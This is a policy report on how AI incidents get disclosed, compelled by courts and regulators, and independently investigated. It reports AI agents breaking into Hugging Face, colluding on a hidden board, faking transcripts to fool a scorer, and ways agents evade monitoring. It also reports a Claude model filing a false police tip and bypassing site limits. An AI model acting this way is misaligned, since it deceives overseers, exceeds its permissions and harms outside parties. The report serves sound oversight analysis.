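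A developer can be caught misreporting only through a source outside the report, such as a victim with a copy, an employee who talks, an auditor or a court order. California's SB 53 helps a little by protecting whistleblowers and letting members of the public report incidents. New York also takes reports from the public, but its legislature removed the whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act. Neither state requires third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, although New York's original bill did and California's expert group had recommended them. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. In November 2026, experts advising California's governor proposed that the state expand incident reporting and add independent testing and verification,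 according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The chance of being caught in a false claim also varies with the kind of claim. A developer that falsely reports that its system refused a request takes almost no risk, so penalties do the least to deter false claims of the kind outsiders find hardest to check.

### What aviation's confidential reports show

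People who make the argument about candor often cite aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

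The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, send the reporter a dated receipt and add many of the reports to a public database. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA uses them to warn airlines and airports about hazards.

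In return, reporters get limited immunity. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's license as long as four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
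- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

ASRS supports the argument about candor, since professionals report their own errors in large numbers when doing so is safe. But it supports leniency for near misses far more than for the incidents at issue here, such as a shooting or a wave of abusive images, which are more like crashes. If a plane crashes, its crew cannot use ASRS to escape penalties, and NASA passes information about accidents and crimes to the authorities.

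ASRS also protects individuals rather than companies, so a closer parallel for AI developers is the FAA's separate program for airlines that disclose their own violations. An airline can avoid a fine under that program, but generally only if it reports the violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it and carries out a fix that the FAA accepts. The FAA can also inspect the airline. After a crash, investigators have flight recorders, radar data and wreckage, so they don't have to rely on anyone's own account. NASA itself warns that ASRS reports are unverified and cannot show how common a problem is.

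US policy on AI now includes both threats and leniency. In November 2026, a month after announcing that disclosure was "not optional," the White House task force discussed letting operators of critical infrastructure report attacks "without fear of legal consequences," according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, described a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to come forward. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described relief for companies that suffer such attacks. Relief for the companies attacked is easier to defend on ASRS's terms, because a hospital that reports a break-in usually did not cause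 it.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's October 9 report is one of the best examples of what self-reporting can achieve. It describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests or internal use. In one, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands. Other models submitted real forms, reached paid public data without paying, or used link shorteners to get around limits on their web access. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarizes the cases.

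The false police tip began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

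*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic could almost certainly have kept quiet without anyone noticing, so by the calculation above it had little to fear from silence, but it disclosed the tip anyway. This is evidence for the argument about candor, although a company also has reason to disclose mild incidents, because doing so does it little harm and makes its other statements more believable.

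The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic told the police it discovered the tip on September 28, and that it notified them on October 7. If the first date is right, most of the delay was a failure of monitoring, since the tip went unnoticed for 72 days and Anthropic reported it nine days after discovering it.

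A reporting deadline would not have fixed that. The tip was far too minor for SB 53, but even if the law had covered it, nine days would have met the 15-day limit, which runs from discovery. Nine days would probably have been late under New York's 72-hour rule. A deadline that runs from discovery puts no pressure on a developer to look for incidents, and a harsh penalty for what it finds could even discourage looking. The FAA's leniency toward companies that find and fix their own violations makes the most sense as a response to this problem.

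The police could check the text and time of the tip against their own copy, but they had to take Anthropic's word for the discovery date and the instructions given to the model. They also had to rely on Anthropic's reading of the transcript, which was that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The report also left out important details. Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased research model had submitted a real government form when a practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. A State Department official told Axios that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. These may be the same case, but Anthropic's report did not name the department or give the number of submissions. The official added that the department had processed none of the applications and that its systems had not been breached, which supports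 Anthropic's description of the impact as minimal. The White House task force nonetheless called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems.

No law required Anthropic to publish, but outside pressure had shaped its search for incidents well before October. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In its first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic found three break-ins. It missed a fourth, which it found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

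## The case for compelling records through courts and regulators

Anthropic chose to share its transcripts with METR, but many attorneys general, regulators and victims' lawyers think a developer should not get to choose whether outsiders read its records after a serious incident. They argue that the law already provides most of what is needed to compel disclosure. Developers of consumer chatbots store chats, alerts and reviewers' notes, and courts have long forced companies to hand over business records. A prosecutor can demand these records now, without waiting for a new kind of log.

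A legal demand also lets investigators, rather than the company, choose the question. If a prosecutor in the courthouse case demands every exchange on the man's accounts from the past year, a response that omits the fictional scene is incomplete, and someone at the company may have to vouch for that response under oath.

### Warrants and subpoenas

In the United States, police generally need a search warrant to get the text of someone's chats. A judge issues the warrant if police show probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime. Officers usually send the warrant to the technology company, whose employees find the records and return copies, rather than search its offices themselves. Prosecutors can usually issue a subpoena without showing probable cause, and they mostly use subpoenas for business records. A company can ask a judge to narrow or cancel either demand,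 but if it simply refuses, a court can hold it in contempt. Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Florida's investigation of OpenAI shows what these powers can achieve. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. According to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*, OpenAI said it identified a ChatGPT account believed to belong to the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, and gave the information to police on its own initiative. A year later, the State Attorney's Office shared chat logs with reporters. CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role* describes messages in which Ikner asked how lethal certain shotgun shells were, when the student union was busiest, and whether three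 victims would attract media attention.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said ChatGPT had given "significant advice" about which gun to use and whether it would work at short range. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. Both may be describing the same messages accurately. They disagree about how to interpret the messages, and the public can follow that dispute by reading them.

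In April 2026 Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation and sent OpenAI subpoenas. The chats were not on the list of demands that the Florida Attorney General's Office published in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, since prosecutors had already reviewed them. The state wanted:

- policies and training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on cooperation with police, from March 2024 to April 2026, with the dates of any changes
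- organization charts, and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT, for three dates
- everything OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting.

These demands concern what the company knew and how it told its staff to act. With the policies and their dates, prosecutors can check whether OpenAI later described its rules correctly. But the list includes no alerts, reviewers' notes or internal messages about Ikner's account. Prosecutors would need those records to learn whether the account was flagged and what anyone did about it.

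A criminal investigation also serves the state before the victims. Prosecutors decide what to ask for and what to release, and victims have little say. Florida gained a second way to get the company's records on June 1, when it filed a civil suit, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026).

### Discovery

Victims who sue can demand records through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Under the federal rules, a company has 30 days to respond to a request for documents. It must also answer written questions under oath and send a witness to testify on its behalf about topics the other side lists. Its lawyers sign its responses to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry. Victims can therefore use discovery to get the reviewers' notes, alert times and staff arguments that Florida's subpoenas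 left out, unless these records are legally privileged or the burden of producing them is out of proportion to the case.

Discovery often starts late. The two sides usually have to meet and plan it first, and a judge may pause it while considering a motion to dismiss, such as the one OpenAI has filed in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

Judges can stop a developer from choosing which chats the other side sees. In the copyright suit by *The New York Times* and other publishers, OpenAI wanted to search a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers could then look for conversations that OpenAI's search might have missed. A sample like this would help little in the courthouse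 case, because it probably wouldn't include the attacker's chats, and nobody could recognize them without the identifying details if it did.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission largely depended on developers' goodwill until its powers over them under the EU AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model.

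*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand any information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The Commission sets a deadline in each request. The company's lawyers may write the answer, but the company remains responsible for errors in it. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a careless omission can bring the same maximum fine as a failure to report an incident.

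If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says their access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the computers that run it, with at least the access that employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the examiners are doing, which would stop the company from learning the test questions.

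This access is best for testing general claims about safeguards. Examiners could give the model the courthouse request a thousand times and count the refusals, but they would not learn from this what it told one man in June.

*Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* (ai-act-law.eu), a recent addition to the act, gives the office its closest equivalent to a police search. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to retain data. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the search is not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether it is necessary. The power covers AI systems rather than models. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, these include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and AI that is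 part of a very large online platform, such as Grok on X. The fine for false answers about such systems is lower, at up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Victims cannot use these powers, but they can try to get the AI Office to use them. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes an online tool for complaints about the systems the office supervises. The office can act on a complaint before it opens an investigation, but it may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. A victim who complains may therefore prompt a search and still be unable to use the resulting records in a lawsuit.

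### Ofcom's information notices

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, require a company to hand over existing documents, generate data, or give a live demonstration of how a system works. Ofcom can fine a company that does not comply up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information is a crime, as is destroying information to keep it from Ofcom. Ofcom can also make the company name a senior manager, whom prosecutors can charge for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent such an offense.

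The act is unusual in helping bereaved families directly. After a child's death, a coroner can ask Ofcom to obtain data about the child's use of an online service, and a 2025 amendment requires Ofcom to order companies to preserve such data in the meantime.

Ofcom's main limitation is that the act was written for social media and search. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X over sexualized images made with Grok. The following month it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of how the act treats chatbots. The government promised to bring all chatbots under the act.

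| Power | Who can use it | What it reaches | Speed | Refusal or false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant (US) | Police, with a judge's approval | Chats and account data | Often days or weeks | Contempt; prison for obstruction |
| Criminal subpoena (US) | Prosecutors | Mainly business records, such as policies | Deadline in the subpoena | Contempt; prison for obstruction |
| Discovery (US federal courts) | Victims and others who sue | Chats, notes, internal messages, testimony | 30 days per request once discovery opens; disputes add months | Court sanctions; prison for perjury |
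| Request for information (EU, Article 91) | Commission | Information needed to judge compliance | Deadline in the request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Evaluation (EU, Article 92) | AI Office and its experts | The model, its code and the computers that run it | Deadline in the decision | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for refusing access |
| Inspection (EU, Article 75a) | AI Office | Records and staff at premises in the EU | Immediate, unless a judge must approve | Police help with entry; up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for false answers |
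| Information notice (UK) | Ofcom | Documents, new data, live demonstrations | Deadline in the notice | Up to 10% of revenue or £18 million; prison |

### Duties to keep records

All of these powers depend on the records still existing. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Amendments delayed the high-risk rules, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The logging duty now starts on December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

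Even then, the duty will do little for the incidents at issue here, because an ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. The duty is also vague about what to log. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, companies must record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but only certain biometric systems have a minimum list of what to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors would not be enough to explain many serious failures, because those failures arise from confusion over who was supposed to check what.

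For chatbots, the more useful duties are those that stop companies from deleting records. Under the Stored Communications Act, US police can require a company that carries or stores communications to preserve a user's records for 90 days, and can renew the demand once, without going to a judge. In the Tumbler Ridge unsealing dispute, OpenAI failed to show that the act applied to ChatGPT. If courts decide that it does not cover chatbots, police may lose their quickest way to preserve chats. Companies must also keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

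### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of the EU's powers concerns the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026 and broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On August 29, four weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests, which covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

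Accounts differ on when the Commission first asked formally about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent requests about them after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates such requests to October. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the earlier requests had been about the companies' general practices and that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents on November 6. Her account is the most direct and detailed. If it is right, the Commission had its powers for 96 days before it used them to ask either company how many incidents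 there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents as the act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal demand cannot quickly fix that lack of knowledge, because a company that has not looked for incidents can truthfully answer that it has found none.

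Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported no further step as of December 6.

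The companies may have a strong legal defense. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, and some lawyers say it therefore does not cover the break-ins. A Commission official replied that the act applies if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. People familiar with the plans gave Bloomberg another argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

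The second argument is probably better. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, which poorly describes an accidental escape. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. This duty applies more clearly to a model already on sale than to one that has never been released. Some of Anthropic's incidents involved released models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which submitted the false tip in Philadelphia.

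The outcome affects access to records as well as fines, because the Commission can use Article 91 only to check compliance with the act. If the act does not cover a test, a company could refuse to hand over the transcripts. The EU would then have the least power to ask about some of the most serious incidents so far.

### Incomplete answers, appeals and deletion

Critics of relying on compelled records point out that even under a legal order, the developer searches its own systems. Its employees decide which accounts belong to a suspect, which databases to query and which dates to cover. A narrow search could miss a second account, like the one the Tumbler Ridge attacker had.

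Lawyers reply that they can question under oath the people who ran the search, and that a judge can appoint a neutral forensic examiner to repeat it. US courts grant direct access to a company's systems sparingly, usually after the company has given them reason to distrust it. The examiner would also need the company's engineers to explain the databases, because a service the size of ChatGPT is too large to copy onto a hard drive.

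An oath makes omissions riskier, though it doesn't reveal them. An employee who might go along with a misleading press release has much more reason to refuse to sign a false declaration. Demanding several kinds of records also makes omissions easier to spot. If an alert refers to a conversation at 9:40 p.m. and the chat file contains nothing from that time, an examiner knows what to ask about. This can expose a missing refusal as well as a missing output, provided the company did not leave out the alert too.

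Delay is a more serious problem. British Columbia's privacy commissioner was still waiting for OpenAI's answers eight months after first asking. Commission inspectors visited the online retailer Temu in Ireland in December 2025 under a different EU law. The Commission later made a preliminary finding that Temu had failed to comply with several requests for documents, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Regulators do pursue incomplete answers, but a victim may wait a long time for the result.

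Regulators can limit the harm from delay. A company that challenges a Commission decision in the EU's courts must normally comply while the case continues. The Commission can also take urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage. A preservation order helps most, because a year's delay does less damage if the records still exist afterward.

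Foreign authorities have a harder time getting records from American companies. When the US message board 4chan ignored Ofcom's information notices, Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus £100 for each further day it did not respond. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to pressure than 4chan because they have offices and customers in Europe that they would not want to lose. But the Article 75a inspection power applies only inside the EU, and many of the people who ran the tests work in California. Police can ask their American counterparts for help under treaties, but this often takes months. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let prosecutors send orders directly to many online services, which must respond within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot counts as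 such a service. Political opposition from the United States could also hinder enforcement, as President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

Legal compulsion is least useful when the records no longer exist. That may be the case if the courthouse attacker deleted his chats or worked through a business customer whose data the developer does not keep. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep, but that duty generally arises only once the company can foresee a lawsuit or receives an order. A developer that deletes old chats on a fixed schedule, before it has any sign of trouble, usually breaks no law.

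## The case for independent investigators

Even when a company has kept its records and a court has obtained them, someone still has to work out what happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI held the records, but its first public explanation left out the agents' main motive. Three outside researchers identified it within a month, after OpenAI let them read many of the same records.

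Supporters of independent investigation want a body with technical expertise, guaranteed access and no stake in the outcome. After a serious incident, it would examine the records, question the staff and publish its findings. They argue that courts do this badly. A prosecutor looks for a crime, and each side in a lawsuit hires experts to support its own version of events. Many suits end in settlements that keep the documents secret, and no one in a court case is responsible for telling other developers how to avoid the same failure.

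### How air-accident investigators work

The usual model for an independent investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Congress funds it, and it has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticize the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of that department that certifies aircraft. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or change a rule, but it publishes its findings and makes recommendations that the FAA has to answer.

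After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes charge of the wreckage. It can enter property, test parts, copy records and subpoena documents and witnesses. Airliners must carry flight data and cockpit voice recorders, so much of the evidence is already recorded when an accident happens. The NTSB's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the crash looks like a deliberate crime. This approach therefore fits a break-in by AI agents better than a shooting involving a chatbot, where the police would lead and a safety board could examine only the chatbot's role.

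The NTSB doesn't employ enough specialists to understand every aircraft, so it makes the manufacturer and the airline "parties" to the investigation. They supply engineers who work under the NTSB's direction, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose findings but have no part in deciding the cause. *Safety in the Skies*, a 1999 RAND study of the agency, warned that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that help investigators are often the ones that victims sue.

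The National Transportation Safety Board looks for the causes of accidents and does not decide who is liable. Federal law bars the board's own reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but litigants can use its investigators' factual reports. This gives engineers less reason to keep quiet while still giving victims the facts.

An accident in January 2024 shows how far these powers reach. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after takeoff, and the NTSB found that the bolts meant to hold it had been missing. Boeing could not produce any record of its staff removing the panel. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the accident before anyone stopped it. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours. When Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information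 and said it would subpoena any records it needed. In 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. Investigators reached that finding without the removal record and the cockpit audio, the two records that would have helped them most.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work separately, without open internet access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, some of them got online and, between July 11 and 13, ran their own code on Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were involved and announced this the next day. California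 later sued OpenAI over the break-in.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed on July 29. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13. The investigators could address seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had requested one of these questions, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

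### How METR examined the agents

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems and had to ask for data. They also could not run the internal model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

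The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and on a copy of an unauthorized message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They nearly had to work with far fewer transcripts. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 that it had selected, then about 200 more. The investigators asked for a broader set, but OpenAI said that assembling it would take too long.

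To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

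When METR repeated the test with the larger set, it matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent. If agents missing from the set had written 5 percent of the messages, a sample of 100 would produce at least 99 matches only about 4 percent of the time. The set therefore included nearly all the agents that wrote on this board, although the test could not detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. The set was a somewhat less complete record of what those agents did, because many transcripts had gaps.

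The additional data changed the findings. On their third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own transcripts. METR would have missed this if it had published after the first two visits.

Three people could not read all this material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the full set for twelve kinds of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people, and then checked selected passages by hand. Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding description. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught any.

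A model from another developer could repeat the searches, which would make a shared bias less likely. OpenAI might object to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, but an investigator could avoid that by running a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers.

### What METR found

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's first statement had mentioned only a combination of models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted METR's count with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. Even two models can run as any number of agents, so OpenAI's statement was accurate but gave readers little idea of the scale.

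The more important difference concerned motive. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database." METR found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how ExploitGym generates the secret string that an agent must submit to prove it has solved a problem. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, a check that OpenAI was not running. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

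OpenAI's explanation had some basis. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, wrote in a summary of the investigation that some agents did seek solutions to particular problems. But the two explanations call for different remedies. A developer that thinks its agents were stealing answers might hide the answers better, but if it knows they were trying to deceive a grader, it also has to worry about every record they can reach.

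Agents faked results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Investigators of an AI incident may therefore have to check whether the system altered the records of what it did, a problem that crash investigators rarely face with an aircraft.

METR also found that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone.

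OpenAI had already described the message board at a security conference on August 5. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, by the company's own account, staff failed for weeks to notice that agents were colluding to cheat. METR's main additions were the scale of the collaboration, the agents' reasons and the tampering. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it had given the agents. METR described the instructions in general terms, saying that they allowed an agent to use only one specified weakness in its target and warned that the agent would fail if it used another approach.

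### What OpenAI kept out of the inquiry

METR could not examine how OpenAI's staff had responded to earlier warnings. According to OpenAI, a security alert on June 27 led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents set up a new board the next day.

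OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or how significant it was, when they dealt with the July problem. Even if that is true, other staff had connected the agents' activity to a message board a week earlier, and an investigator would want to know whom they told. If an airline kept flying a plane after a mechanic reported a fault, the NTSB would make that decision central to its inquiry. Here the public has only OpenAI's account, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

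The agreement also excluded events after July 13. On July 19, agents gained extensive control over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some ran on a different internal model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. METR had no transcripts of these events. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the commentary on the two reports concerned such limits, including the six days on site.

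METR was also not allowed to ask whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. In September, outside researchers traced agent activity to more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune. Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face incident, whether it knew of similar cases, Fortune reported.

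OpenAI later allowed outsiders to investigate one of the excluded subjects. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, METR reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. This work supplied some of the missing information, but OpenAI again decided whether it would happen.

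### Who controls access, money and redactions

OpenAI did not pay METR a fee for the August investigation, but gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. METR says on its website that AI companies also give it access and tokens for its other research. In its report on the break-in, METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with these companies. It knew that what it wrote might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions. Boeing cannot refuse an NTSB investigation, so the NTSB does not have to consider whether its reports will discourage future access.

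OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to the company. It also cut some details of how the internal model was trained and used. METR states on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This statement is useful because METR would have had to change it if OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and they could not agree on how to describe it.

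Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material from the public. Raw reasoning could help a competitor copy a model's training, and figures on the agents' budgets could show how much computing power a company uses. These are weaker reasons for keeping it from an investigator bound to secrecy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. The NTSB protects trade secrets too, but it decides for itself what to keep secret, and it can publish a trade secret to protect public safety after hearing the company's objections.

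METR has shown that it will criticize companies it relies on for access. In March, it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the public version's redactions (METR, 2026). In May, it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the automation of AI research in another risk report, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence (METR, 2026). Anthropic had given METR an internal review, and METR had also seen five passages missing from the public version.

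The limits of this approach became clearer in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. Readers are still better off than if they had only Anthropic's word, especially since METR said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But if METR misread the redacted evidence, other experts have little chance of finding the mistake.

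Investigators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

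Outsiders cannot settle this without the company's findings and the messages. A developer may reasonably limit what its staff share with an evaluator, but even if OpenAI's account is correct, the firings could make other employees more cautious with METR. Whistleblower laws offer those employees limited reassurance, since they mostly protect people who report problems to the government or their superiors, and METR is a private organization.

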